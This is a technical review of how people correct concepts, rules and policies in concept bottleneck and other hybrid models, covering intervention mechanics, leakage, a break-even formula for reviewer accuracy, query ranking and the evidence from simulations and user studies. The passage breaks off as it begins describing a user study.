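# Human correction of learned concepts, rules and policies: methods, reviewers and evidence

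## What does it mean to correct a learned concept, rule or policy?

A neural network turns an input into an answer through layers of numbers that people cannot read. A hybrid system combines such a network with a part that people can read, such as a list of named features, a set of if-then rules or a decision tree. A person can then dispute a specific item in the readable part. For example, if the system reports a bone spur in an x-ray, a radiologist might judge that the "spur" is a flaw in the image and change that entry while keeping the rest of the analysis. A reviewer is a person who inspects a system's output or reasoning in this way and may correct it.

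Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, used 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and split the task of identifying the species into two stages. A neural network predicts 112 attributes of the bird, such as wing colour and beak shape, and a much simpler second stage predicts the species from those attributes alone. Each attribute is a concept, meaning a named feature that the model detects and then uses to predict the species. The design is called a concept bottleneck model because everything that reaches the answer passes through the concepts. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, surveyed 123 papers on such models and found that 72 used this bird dataset. The dataset is a good teaching example, but they object to it because correcting a bird's wing colour has no clear practical stake.

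### Concept values, rules and policies

In an intervention, a person replaces a concept value that the model predicted, and the model recomputes its answer. Suppose a simple bird classifier has a few concepts, including "red breast" and "hooked beak", and one rule, that a bird with both is a red-breasted parrot. Given a photograph of such a parrot in deep shade, the detector misses the red breast, so the rule does not apply and the system outputs another species. *V-CEM* (De Santis, 2025) uses nearly the same case. The reviewer changes "red breast" from absent to present, and the system applies its rule again and outputs the right species.

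Now suppose the system has learned the rule without the beak condition. It labels every robin a parrot even though the detector identifies every robin's features correctly, so there is no wrong concept value to fix. The correction is to add the missing beak condition to the rule. Marking a robin's breast as not red could remove that bird's parrot label, but it would record a false value and leave the next robin mislabelled. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (Steinmann, Stammer and colleagues, 2023) separates errors in the detector from errors in the stage that turns concepts into an answer, because they call for different remedies.

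How easily a person can make that change depends on the form of the second stage. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, it is a linear formula with 22,400 weights, one for each pairing of attribute and species. A person can inspect this formula but would hardly call it a rule. *Interpretable Hierarchical Concept Reasoning through Attention-Guided Graph Learning* (Debot, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that stores logic rules. People can add, change or replace these rules during training, and software can check them against a constraint such as "a bird with black wings is never a pigeon". For each photograph, a neural network selects which stored rule to apply, so a reviewer can read the selected rule without learning why the network selected it.

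The third object is a policy, the mapping from situations to actions that an agent has learned. Suppose a camera in a nature reserve uses the bird classifier and, after each photograph, keeps filming, alerts a ranger or shuts down to save its battery. Its behaviour may be bad even if every species label is right. For example, it might have learned to shut down after photographing a pigeon, because pigeons are common and seldom lead to anything worth filming, and so miss a hawk that was following the pigeon. A reviewer could override that one shutdown or change the policy behind it. Policies are harder to judge than labels because the harm from an action may only appear several steps later, and each action affects what the agent encounters next. It can help to write a specification, a formal statement of what the behaviour must satisfy, such as "never shut down within five minutes of seeing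 a bird of prey".

The same structure appears in higher-stakes settings. Debot and colleagues give the example of a car in which "pedestrian present" influences "danger in front", which leads to "press brakes". Skirzyński and colleagues point to software in which a language model answers fixed questions about a situation and a rule maps the answers to a decision, such as whether an agent may take its next action. The questions serve as concepts, and a person can dispute an answer or the rule.

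### The steps of a correction, and how each can fail

In any correction, the system shows its reasoning; the reviewer notices a fault, decides on a change and enters it; and the system recomputes or retrains. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes human oversight in general as a similar loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. It argues that the loop works only if the relevant information is available, the person detects it, interprets it correctly and is able to act, and a workable action is available.

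The first step fails when the fault lies in something the system does not show. Skirzyński and colleagues demonstrated this with cartoon robots, which models had to sort into two types by their body parts. The researchers had written the true rule themselves, so they knew which concepts mattered. One version of the concept list covered only six of ten kinds of foot, and 40% of the test robots had a foot of some other kind. When the dataset's true values replaced the model's predictions for every listed concept, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. No person took part in this simulation, but a human reviewer who corrected every listed concept without error would have hit the same limit.

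Reviewers have to notice an error before they can correct it, which is difficult in itself. In Koh and colleagues' bird model, about 3.4% of the concept values were wrong, or roughly four of the 112 values for each photograph. Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than the evidence warrants.

People can spot a wrong entry without knowing the right value, and when unsure they may change an entry that was already correct. In the robot task, setting all the uncertain concepts to their true values raised a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 84.5% to 92.0%. A simulated expert who was right about each concept 80% of the time raised it only to 86.0%. Limiting the same expert to one concept per robot gave a better result, 88.6%, presumably because each additional edit could replace a right value with a wrong one.

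Reviewers may fail to enter a change for more practical reasons. A hospital may let a radiologist edit a report but not the model that drafted it, and a reviewer with two minutes per case will not make a change that takes ten minutes.

Finally, setting a concept to its true value can make a model's answer worse. Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a concept bottleneck model that had learned its concepts from machine-made labels. It classified 71.9% of robots correctly before any intervention and 53.6% after the researchers set every uncertain concept to its true value, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two types. The second stage had learned to rely on extra information in the detector's raw output, which the interventions removed.

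### One-case and lasting corrections

An intervention in Koh and colleagues' design is a one-case correction. It changes the output for the photograph under review but not the model, so if the detector misses red breasts in shade, the reviewer will have to make the same fix for the next shaded parrot. A lasting correction changes how the model handles future cases. Rewriting a rule, retraining the detector and altering a policy are lasting corrections, but overriding one of an agent's actions is not. Gaube and colleagues make nearly the same distinction between real-time oversight, where a radiologist corrects one patient's report, and systemic oversight, where a designer watches performance over many cases and eventually retrains the system.

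Steinmann and colleagues built a system in between, which stores each correction with a numerical encoding of the photograph that prompted it. When the encoding of a new photograph falls within a set distance of a stored one, the system applies the old correction without asking a person. On altered versions of the bird photographs, species accuracy rose from 64.8% to 69.1% overall, and from 5.0% to 88.7% among photographs that matched a stored mistake. The corrections were again simulated, and fine-tuning the model, which takes more computing, did better on average, at 74.7%. If the designer sets the distance too large, the system will apply corrections to the wrong photographs, for example by labeling birds as having a red breast when they don't.

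A mistaken lasting correction repeats its error, and the damage may not show at first. In the robot example, the true rule counted knees against one type, but both types could have knees and the detector could only guess whether a robot had them. A practitioner might reasonably forbid the model to count knees against that type. When Skirzyński and colleagues imposed this constraint, accuracy before any intervention rose. But knees were also the concept that most often needed correcting. With the constraint, the gain from correcting every concept fell from about 8 points to 1 or 2, and the unconstrained model was more accurate after the corrections.

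### When correction raises accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases that the model gets right by itself. The repair rate *d* is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer turns into right ones, and the false-override rate *h* is the share of its right outputs that the reviewer turns into wrong ones. Wrong outputs make up a share 1 − *a* of all cases, so the reviewer gains (1 − *a*)*d*. Right outputs make up *a*, so the reviewer loses *ah*. The accuracy of the final decisions, or team accuracy, is therefore

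team accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*)*d* − *ah*

and correction helps only if the gain exceeds the loss, which rearranges to

*d*/*h* > *a*/(1 − *a*).

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) derives the same identity for chains of language-model calls in which a later call may change an earlier answer. It is an accounting identity that requires no psychological assumptions, and it holds exactly for any set of cases scored by the same standard before and after the correction.

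Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and a reviewer corrects half of its wrong answers but also makes 5% of its right answers wrong. Out of 1,000 cases, the model gets 900 right and 100 wrong. The reviewer corrects 50 answers and makes 45 wrong, so these 95 changes raise the team's accuracy only to 90.5%.

The same reviewer would be a great help to a weaker model and a liability to a stronger one:

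| Model accuracy | Required ratio *d*/*h* | Highest tolerable *h* if the reviewer repairs every error | Effect of a reviewer with *d* = 50%, *h* = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 33.3% | +8.75 points |
| 90% | 9 | 11.1% | +0.5 points |
| 95% | 19 | 5.3% | −2.25 points |
| 99% | 99 | 1.0% | −4.45 points |

The more accurate the model, the more discriminating the reviewer must be, and the required ratio rises steeply as accuracy approaches 100%. The ratio also depends on what the reviewer edits. Koh and colleagues' bird model, in the version with separately trained stages, named the species correctly 76% of the time, so a reviewer who overrides species labels needs a ratio of about 3. Its individual concept values were right 96.6% of the time, so a reviewer who edits those one by one needs a ratio of about 28 just to avoid making them worse overall.

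*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026), which concerns automated checking of language models' claims, splits the repair rate and the false-override rate into two steps: flagging an answer and then changing it. The repair rate is the chance of detecting an error times the chance of then correcting it. The false-override rate is the chance of flagging a right answer times the chance of then making it wrong. A reviewer who notices 70% of errors and finds the right replacement for 70% of those has a repair rate of 49%. In a yes-or-no decision, rejecting a wrong answer is enough to correct it, but a reviewer who rejects one of 200 species must still identify the right one.

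A reviewer who cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones overrides both equally often, so *d* can be no higher than *h*. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prove in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that, for yes-or-no decisions, such a reviewer cannot be expected to improve on any model that beats chance. If the model is 70% accurate and the reviewer accepts a random 70% of its recommendations, the expected accuracy of the final decisions is 58%.

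People's corrections can be better than random and still fall well short of break-even. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with ordinary car-buying experience to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with AI advice that was fixed at 75% correct. Participants who saw only the AI's overall verdict repaired 43.8% of its errors and overrode 32.2% of its right answers. The first rate was about 1.4 times the second, but it had to be 3 times the second to break even. Team accuracy was 61.8%, about 13 points below the advice alone. Another group saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications, all with explanations. Its team accuracy was higher, at 66.9%, because participants left more of the right advice alone. They repaired a smaller share of the AI's errors, 35.4%.

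Team accuracy alone would not have shown that. Reitich gives a starker example from published results in which GPT-4 revised its own answers to 200 school mathematics problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. The scores would be the same whether the model corrected none of its nine errors and changed eight right answers to wrong ones, or corrected all nine and changed seventeen right answers to wrong ones.

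### Costs, time and later cases

The formula weights every error equally. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by the severity of harm as well as its likelihood, and severity can greatly change the break-even point. If each error the reviewer repairs would have done ten times as much harm as each error the reviewer introduces, the required ratio at 90% accuracy drops from 9 to 0.9. A reviewer who intervenes too readily may be worth having when the model's misses are disastrous and false alarms do little harm.

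Reviewers' time is missing too. Skirzyński and colleagues propose a measure of work saved, which subtracts the share of concepts a person has to check from the share of cases a system can settle. They tried it on models that validated Sudoku boards and deferred the uncertain ones. Verifying every concept on the deferred boards raised the share of boards the standard concept bottleneck model could settle from 79.8% to 88.5%, but reduced the work saved from 79.8% to 74.5%. Results varied widely between runs.

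The formula covers one pass over one set of cases. A one-case correction doesn't change *a*, but a lasting correction raises or lowers *a* for everything that follows, and only a test on fresh cases will show which. As *a* rises, a reviewer needs a higher ratio for further one-case corrections to help. If the reviewer's rule edits lift a model from 90% to 95%, the ratio needed rises from 9 to 19.

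## What happens inside a model when a person corrects a concept?

The two stages of a concept bottleneck model can be written as functions. The encoder *g* turns an input *x*, such as a photograph, into a list of predicted concept values, ĉ = *g*(*x*), which are usually numbers between 0 and 1. The predictor *f* turns that list into an answer. The full prediction is therefore

ŷ = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

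Suppose a reviewer corrects the concepts in some set *S*. The reviewer's values *c* replace the predicted values in *S*, the other predicted values stay as they were, and the model runs the predictor again on the mixed list:

ŷ′ = *f*(*c* for the concepts in *S*, ĉ for the rest).

The encoder doesn't run again after a person corrects a concept, so the model's predictions for related concepts don't change. If the encoder missed a red breast because of poor light, it may well have misread the wing colour too, and that error will remain.

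The edit also concerns only the value inside the model. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may help a model grade knee arthritis even if it does not cause the arthritis. Correcting a wrong value for swelling can still improve the grade, even though reducing the swelling would not cure the arthritis.

### A correction worked by hand

In the earlier example of the parrot in deep shade, suppose the encoder outputs a value for each of six concepts. The predictor is linear, so it multiplies each value by a weight, adds up the products and subtracts 5. If the total *s* is positive, the answer is "red-breasted parrot". The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−*s*), converts the total into a probability.

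| Concept | Weight | Predicted value | Contribution | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red breast | +3 | 0.3 | +0.90 | 1 |
| Hooked beak | +3 | 0.9 | +2.70 | 1 |
| Green wings | +1 | 0.8 | +0.80 | 1 |
| Long tail | +0.5 | 0.5 | +0.25 | 1 |
| Webbed feet | −2 | 0.1 | −0.20 | 0 |
| Streaked belly | −1 | 0.2 | −0.20 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 4.25, so the total is −0.75 and the probability of a parrot is 32%. The model therefore rejects the right answer. If a reviewer changes "red breast" from 0.3 to 1, the total rises by 3 × 0.7 = 2.1 to 1.35 and the probability to 79%, so the model gets the answer right. Changing "long tail" from 0.5 to 1 instead adds only 0.25 to the total. The probability is then 38%, and the model still rejects the right answer. Correcting all six values raises the probability to 92%.

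With a linear predictor, correcting a concept changes the output by the concept's weight times the size of the correction. A large error in a concept with a tiny weight hardly matters, and neither does a small error in a heavily weighted one.

In some versions of Koh and colleagues' bird model, the predictor takes raw concept scores with no upper or lower limit, so no score naturally means "certainly present". To correct a concept, the researchers replaced its score with the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training if the concept was present, or the 5th percentile if it was absent.

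Other designs represent each concept by a list of numbers, and a correction replaces that list with a learned one for "present" or "absent". Skirzyński and colleagues tested one such design, ProbCBM, which learns the two lists by matching them to its own concept detector. When the detector cannot recognise a concept, the two lists come out almost identical, so a correction gives the model almost no information. On a version of the robot task in which 87.5% of robots belonged to one type, ProbCBM assigned every robot to that type, and perfectly correcting up to one concept per robot left its accuracy at 87.5%. The same corrections raised a standard concept bottleneck model's accuracy from 83.9% to 95.2%.

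A single answer can also set several values at once. Koh and colleagues grouped related concepts, so a reviewer who names the wing colour sets "red wing", "black wing" and every other wing-colour concept. *Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Uyterlinde, Mishra and Mettes, 2026) arranges concepts in a hierarchy, where switching off "animal" also switches off "dog". In an ordinary concept bottleneck model, "dog" would stay on and keep influencing the prediction.

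### Independent, sequential and joint training

How much a correction helps depends on what the predictor saw during training. Write *c* for the true concept values and *y* for the true answer, and let *L*_C and *L*_Y measure the errors in the concepts and the answer. Koh and colleagues compared three training methods:

- **Independent:** the encoder learns to predict concepts by minimising *L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*), and the predictor separately learns from the true concept values by minimising *L*_Y(*f*(*c*), *y*).
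- **Sequential:** the encoder learns first, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's output by minimising *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*).
- **Joint:** both learn together by minimising *L*_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ*L*_C(*g*(*x*), *c*).

The number λ sets how much concept accuracy counts in joint training. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary neural network, and nothing in training makes its middle layer match the concept names.

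Before any correction, the joint model had the lowest error of the three on the bird task. It named the wrong species for 19.9% of photographs, compared with 24.0% for the independent model and 24.3% for the sequential model. An ordinary network was wrong for 17.5%. In the knee x-ray task, the independent model had the smallest error of the three when the true values replaced the predictions for all ten concepts.

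This makes sense given how the models were trained. The independent model's predictor was trained on true values, which are what a correction supplies. Without corrections, it has to work with imperfect predictions, which it wasn't trained on. The sequential and joint predictors were trained on the encoder's output, so true values differ from their usual input. One joint x-ray model with λ = 0.01 even had a slightly larger error after true values replaced its predicted ones.

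This explanation does not account for another of Koh and colleagues' results. When they replaced the x-ray model's three-layer predictor with a linear one, accuracy before correction was similar but the model gained less from corrections, and they could not say why. A developer therefore has to test a model with corrections to find out how much they help, because its concept accuracy and final accuracy are not enough to show this.

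### Leakage

Leakage occurs when concept values carry information about the answer beyond what the concept names mean. Suppose a jointly trained encoder gives "red breast" a value of about 0.97 for parrots and 0.62 for robins. Both values correctly indicate a red breast, but the predictor can learn to classify any bird with a value above 0.8 as a parrot, without using information about the beak.

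Now a reviewer checks a robin, agrees that its breast is red and enters 1. The predictor can no longer distinguish this bird from a parrot, and a right answer becomes wrong. The reviewer was right about the bird, but the correction erased the difference between 0.62 and 0.97, which the predictor had used to tell the two birds apart.

Skirzyński and colleagues tested this by "correcting" each model with its own answers, rounding the selected concept values to 0 or 1. In the robin's case, 0.62 would become 1. Rounding doesn't change which concepts the model predicts are present, so any loss of accuracy must come from replacing the values.

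On the robots selected for correction, a concept bottleneck model with machine-labelled concepts lost 11.3 points of accuracy when its concept predictions were rounded and 14.7 points when they were replaced with the true values. Most of the loss therefore did not depend on the content of the corrections. A model with concepts written by a language model lost 7.8 points in both cases. A standard model that had learned the right concepts from accurate labels lost no accuracy from rounding and gained 25.4 points from the true values.

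The same problem appeared in images of skin lesions. A model trained on clinicians' annotations of seven concepts improved from 69.0% to 83.8% accuracy when the researchers corrected every concept. A model whose concepts were labelled automatically started at 69.7% and fell to 60.0% after up to two corrections per image, so choosing between the two by initial accuracy would have selected the one that correction made worse. In a single run on 25 bird species, a model with automatically labelled concepts fell from 84.8% to 44.5% after correction.

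The obvious remedy is to train the two stages independently and pass only 0s and 1s between them. This closes most of the extra channel, but it also discards legitimate information about the encoder's confidence, so accuracy falls. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model that can process images to describe each picture in words. Software then removes the class names, and a separate classifier receives only the text. The paper describes this design as free of leakage by construction. The classifier receives no pixels, but a captioning model that recognises a bird's species might still describe a typical member of that species instead of the bird in the picture.

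The rounding test is easy to run because it needs only cases with known answers, without reviewers or concept labels. It would be sensible to run it before letting anyone correct a model's concepts.

### Choosing which concept to ask about

A reviewer with 112 concept values to check needs to know which to check first. Koh and colleagues picked bird concepts at random. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared random choice with several ways of ranking the concepts, again using the dataset's true values as the corrections.

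The simplest method ranks concepts by uncertainty. Each concept gets the score 1/|ĉ − 0.5|, which rises as the encoder's value ĉ gets closer to 0.5. In the parrot example, "long tail" ranks first because its value is exactly 0.5, even though correcting it cannot change the answer.

Ranking by expected change takes the predictor into account. The system tries setting the concept to 0 and to 1, measures how far the prediction moves each time, and weights the two movements by how probable the encoder considers each value:

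score = (1 − ĉ) × *D*(ŷ with the concept at 0, ŷ) + ĉ × *D*(ŷ with the concept at 1, ŷ).

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. "Red breast" scores about 0.19 and "long tail" about 0.007, so the system would ask about the breast.

In the experiments, halving the error in naming bird species took 43 corrected concepts per photograph when the concepts were chosen at random and 12 when they were ranked by uncertainty. The difference was smaller when one answer covered a whole group of concepts, with random choice needing 11 of the 28 groups and uncertainty 7. No ranking was best in every experiment. Expected change did best on a set of skin images, though its lead over random choice was smaller.

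Both rankings rely on the encoder's probabilities, so they handle confident errors badly. If the encoder had given the parrot's red breast a value of 0.02 instead of 0.3, it would have ranked last of the six by uncertainty, and its expected change would have dropped by about 90%. Shin and colleagues also tried ranking concepts by their actual error. That worked very well, but it requires already knowing the true values that the reviewer would be asked for.

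In their 2026 tests, Skirzyński and colleagues used a more direct score called responsiveness, which is the probability that the reviewer's answer would change the model's verdict. For the parrot, "red breast" has a responsiveness of 0.3 because, by the encoder's estimate, there is a 30% chance that the reviewer would say "present" and reverse the verdict. The other five concepts score zero because no answer about any one of them could reverse the verdict on its own. The researchers asked for corrections only when the highest available score exceeded 0.2, which avoids many questions that are unlikely to change the verdict.

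Cost comes in twice. Computing the ranking takes some work: for *k* concepts, expected change requires 2*k* + 2 runs of the predictor, or 226 for the 112 bird concepts, compared with one run for uncertainty. Shin and colleagues write the total cost of correcting *n* concepts as roughly

τ_g + (2*k* + 2)τ_f + *n*τ_i,

where τ_g and τ_f are the costs of running the encoder and the predictor once and τ_i is the cost of one human correction. A small predictor runs in far less time than an expert needs to examine an image, so the extra runs are normally worth it. In their simulations, random choice caught up only when human time was very cheap relative to computing, which they consider unrealistic.

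Some concepts also take longer to check than others. For their Sudoku task, Skirzyński and colleagues scored each concept by

ĉ(1 − ĉ) × |*f* with the concept at 1 − *f* with the concept at 0| / cost.

When both concepts take equally long to examine, "red breast" scores 0.133 and "hooked beak" 0.032. If the breast is in deep shade and takes five times as long to examine as the beak, "hooked beak" scores higher, even though no answer about the beak could change the verdict. The score suits its intended purpose of raising a system's confidence enough to settle a case without a full human review, but it is less suited to finding wrong answers.

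### How much simulated corrections gain

In an early experiment by Koh and colleagues, a model graded arthritis in x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3. Supplying the true values of two of its ten concepts cut the typical error (root mean square error) from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Its system computes one list of concept values from an image and another from the text of each class name, then picks the class whose list matches best, counting only the five concepts that contribute most. The test used 50,000 test photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and a vocabulary of 4,751 concepts. The simulated corrector added a fixed amount to the value of every concept labelled as present and left the others unchanged.

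Accuracy rose from 81.74% to 87.06%. The edits repaired 41.08% of the errors and spoiled 2.67% of the right answers, which agrees with the formula for team accuracy:

0.8174 + (0.1826 × 0.4108) − (0.8174 × 0.0267) = 0.8706.

That means errors were repaired on about 3,750 photographs and right answers were spoiled on 1,090. The repair rate was 15 times the false-override rate, and at this level of accuracy 4.5 times would have been enough to break even.

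The size and form of the edit made a very large difference, as the other variants on the same photographs show. The unit here is the 90th percentile of the model's positive concept values, which is a large value for that model.

| Edit to the concept values | Repair rate | False-override rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 81.74% |
| Add 0.5 units to each concept labelled present | 41.08% | 2.67% | 87.06% |
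| Add 1 unit to each | 51.06% | 7.80% | 84.69% |
| Add 2 units to each | 52.81% | 17.28% | 77.26% |
| Set every concept not labelled present to zero | 26.96% | 43.96% | 50.73% |
| Replace all values with the 0-or-1 labels | 45.71% | 49.76% | 49.41% |

Stronger edits repaired a few more errors but spoiled many more right answers. Full replacement, the closest to an intervention in the original sense, repaired more errors than the mild edit but lowered accuracy by 32 points overall. Shi and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of the values' magnitudes and to gaps in the labels, which treat everything undetected as absent. The headline figure is the best result from five edits tried on the test photographs themselves, so it probably overstates the method's benefit a little.

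A bigger concern is that an object detector produced the labels by searching each training photograph only for concepts that a language model had listed for the photograph's true class. The test labels appear to come from the same procedure. If so, an edit to a picture of a barber chair could boost only concepts from the "barber chair" list, so the corrector was in effect hinting at the answer.

Another of their analyses indicates how much such a hint can improve accuracy. Deleting every concept outside the true class's list, regardless of what the picture showed, raised accuracy from 81.91% to 86.46%, most of the way to the headline result. But the same deletion lowered accuracy from 81.44% to 80.86% in a second model, which had learned to treat unsearched concepts as unknown instead of absent.

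Shi and colleagues ran a control in which they shuffled the labels among the concepts, and accuracy fell to 81.08%. Boosting an arbitrary handful of concepts is therefore not enough. But shuffling also breaks the link between the labels and the true class, so we can't tell from this control whether the correct labels helped by describing the picture or by revealing the answer.

Cagliyan and colleagues tested an explicit hint on images from the 20 classes their system most often got wrong, adding to each caption the top-ranked phrase for the image's true class. Accuracy rose from 41.7% to 55.5% on birds and by 12 to 13 points on flowers and everyday objects. The phrase did not have to match the picture. The test shows that the classifier responds to the text, but a reviewer who knew the class well enough to pick the phrase could have entered the class instead.

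Even the standard bird experiments have a version of this problem. Koh and colleagues replaced the noisy annotations with the majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. The "true value" for a photograph therefore describes its species, and the simulated corrector has to know the species to look it up. Koh and colleagues did skip any body part that was out of view, and they called the results optimistic. When Skirzyński and colleagues instead used the raw annotations of each photograph, a model for only 25 species reached 70.6% after they corrected all 312 concepts.

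Some tests also assume that the corrector knows which cases are wrong. Uyterlinde and colleagues simulated corrections only on misclassified images, where their hierarchical edits fixed 19% more cases than edits to a comparable flat model. This figure doesn't measure how often such edits would make a correct classification wrong.

### Unsure and mistaken reviewers

Simulated correctors are normally both correct and certain. A real reviewer looking at a bird in deep shade may want to say "probably red". In the worked example, entering 0.7 for the breast gives a 61% probability of a parrot and entering 0.5 gives 46%, so the prediction depends on which number is used to express the reviewer's doubt.

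In *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems*, Collins, Barker and colleagues (2023) used simulations and people's judgements to study how uncertainty in corrections affects concept-based models. Using chest x-rays and blended handwritten digits, they gave corrections with varying levels of uncertainty to models trained on definite labels. The corrections became much less useful, in some cases at low levels of uncertainty. Training on uncertain concept labels helped, but too much uncertainty in training made the models worse.

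The people who originally annotated the bird photographs could mark a judgement as "guessing", "probably" or "definitely". The probability that the researchers assigned to "probably" sometimes greatly changed the models' accuracy, as did the way they distributed the remaining probability. Someone who thinks a beak is probably dagger-shaped may be wavering between that and one similar shape. Spreading the remaining probability over every possible shape, including ones the person had ruled out, made the corrections considerably less useful.

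To get better data, Collins and colleagues recruited 89 people online and asked each to describe two birds using 28 groups of concepts, with adjustable bars to show how likely each option was. About half the photographs were ones the models tended to get wrong. Most people's probabilities were reasonably accurate, but a few people's were far off, and on average participants set small probabilities too low and large ones too high. Some of their values corrected a model's wrong answer, and others made a right answer wrong. Models trained with uncertain labels handled these values better, but still not well. Unlike participants in user studies of interventions, these people never saw a model's output, so the study tested the quality of the values they would enter but not whether they would notice an error.

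How much corrections help also depends on how the reviewer's mistakes are spread across concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues compared their simulated expert, who was right 80% of the time on every concept, with a language model that looked at the robot's picture and was about as accurate overall. A standard concept bottleneck model achieved 42% of the gain from perfect corrections when the expert corrected it, and 11% when the language model did.

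The difference came from knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, on which the language model did no better than chance. When the researchers swapped only the two correctors' answers about knees, the results swapped too. With up to one correction per robot, accuracy rose from 83.9% to 88.5% with the language model and fell from 88.6% to 84.0% with the expert. A reviewer's average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to their usefulness, which depends on their accuracy on the concepts that the model gets wrong and that affect the answer. The concepts that are hard for the model may well be hard for people too.

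One response is to let the system learn when a particular reviewer is worth asking. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, give the model an extra option for each concept and for the final answer, which is to defer to a human. A wrong value from the model costs 1. Deferring costs a fixed amount κ for the expert's time, plus 1 if the expert is wrong. To keep the expected cost down, the model should defer when

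P(model wrong) − P(expert wrong) > κ.

In the parrot example, the encoder predicts "absent" for the breast concept, with a 30% chance of error if its probabilities are accurate. Deferring to an expert with a 20% chance of error is better if κ is below 0.1. If the expert's chance of error is 40%, the model should keep its own value however small κ is.

The rule adds up the errors in all the concepts and the answer without accounting for how much each concept affects the answer. The model's prediction about the tail has a 50% chance of being wrong, so the rule ranks asking about the tail above asking about the breast, although only the breast could change the answer.

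Training such a system also requires records of the expert's answers on many cases. Few datasets have them, so Pugnana and colleagues simulated experts with accuracies of 100%, 80% and 60% on artificial data. For a set of everyday images, they had real human labels for the objects but not for the concepts, so they had to assume that experts labeled the concepts perfectly. The system's behavior depended heavily on κ, the penalty they set for using the expert's time. On the artificial data, the system tended to hand every final answer to the human when κ was below 0.05.

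### Making a concept correction last

If the same concept repeatedly causes errors, correcting each case separately wastes the reviewer's time. Suppose the parrot model has a seventh concept, "leafy background", and its predictor gives that concept a positive weight because most parrots in the training photographs sat in trees. The encoder may detect leaves perfectly, but the predictor should not treat them as evidence of a parrot.

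A reviewer can mark the concept as one that should not count, and a developer can then retrain the predictor with a penalty for relying on it:

loss = Σᵢ *L*_Y(*f*(*c*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ) + μ Σᵢ Σₖ *m*ₖ (∂*s*(*c*ᵢ)/∂*c*ₖ)².

The first sum is the ordinary training error over all photographs *i*. In the second, *m*ₖ is 1 if the reviewer marked concept *k* and 0 otherwise. The derivative measures how much the predictor's total *s* changes when the value of concept *k* changes slightly, and μ sets the strength of the penalty. For a linear predictor, the derivative is the concept's weight, so the penalty is proportional to the squared weight. Raising μ pushes the weight of "leafy background" towards zero while the other weights adjust to fit the data.

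That adjustment can defeat the purpose. If the model also has a concept for "perched on a branch", the weight on that concept may grow, so the model keeps using the same shortcut. With a more complex predictor, switching the corrected concept fully on or off might still change the answer, because the penalty limits only the effect of small changes around the training examples.

A blunter option is to delete the concept by setting its weight to zero, with or without retraining. The effect on accuracy depends on the task. Shi and colleagues ranked concepts automatically by how strongly the class names activated them. Removing the bottom 2,751 of the 4,751 ImageNet concepts left accuracy unchanged at about 81.7%. In bird classification, where small details separate the species, removing 70 of 370 concepts cut accuracy from 76.5% to 68.4%, and retraining recovered only about two points.

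People can choose which concepts to remove, as they also do with some game-playing agents. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2023) added a concept layer to already trained networks. Participants in their user study pruned concepts they judged irrelevant to a class, and accuracy improved on images from a setting that differed from the training data. The edits required no retraining and no images from the new setting. Human judgement has an advantage in such cases because the training data alone give no reason to distrust a concept such as leaves.

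But a plausible deletion can be wrong. In the robot task, for example, the constraint on knees wrongly set the concept's weight to zero, so later corrections to knees could no longer change the answer. Training accuracy fell only from 93.0% to 91.5%, a drop a developer might easily accept.

A person can edit a concept's association with particular classes without changing the whole concept. Shi and colleagues found that their system confused barber chairs with barbershops partly because it associated "a customer" more strongly with the shop. They traced this to the language model that supplied the training scores, which had rated the phrase's similarity to "barbershop" at 0.36 and to "barber chair" at 0.31. Making the two associations equal corrected five predictions in a sample of 100 and introduced two new errors. The change applies to every future picture of either class, so the new errors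 matter as well as the corrections, and a sample of 100 is small for judging either.

Steinmann and colleagues built a memory that reapplies past corrections to similar photographs without changing the encoder or the predictor. A mistaken entry is therefore easy to remove, unlike a mistake absorbed in retraining. However, the memory does not protect against leakage. If entering a concept's true value for one photograph of a robin turns a right answer into a wrong one, the memory can cause the same error in every similar photograph.

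## Do people's concept corrections lead to better decisions?

Most of the evidence that concept corrections help comes from simulations, and medical papers still rely on them. In *Less Annotation, More Interpretation* (2026), a paper on cancer imaging, diagnoses improved when software replaced every wrong concept value with the dataset's label. *NeRD* (2026) reports a "clinician intervention" on skin images, but no clinician took part, and the software corrected only cases that the model had misdiagnosed. Real reviewers also see the cases the model got right, and they usually make the final decision themselves.

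### Emails and sparrows

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) let members of the public use the controls. Of the 705 people in the analysis, 363 sorted emails into legitimate and fraudulent, and 342 sorted photographs of sparrows into two similar species, Le Conte's and Savannah. Each person judged ten items, and the model was right on eight of them. Nobody found out during the task whether their answers were correct, but the five most accurate people in each condition earned a £5 bonus.

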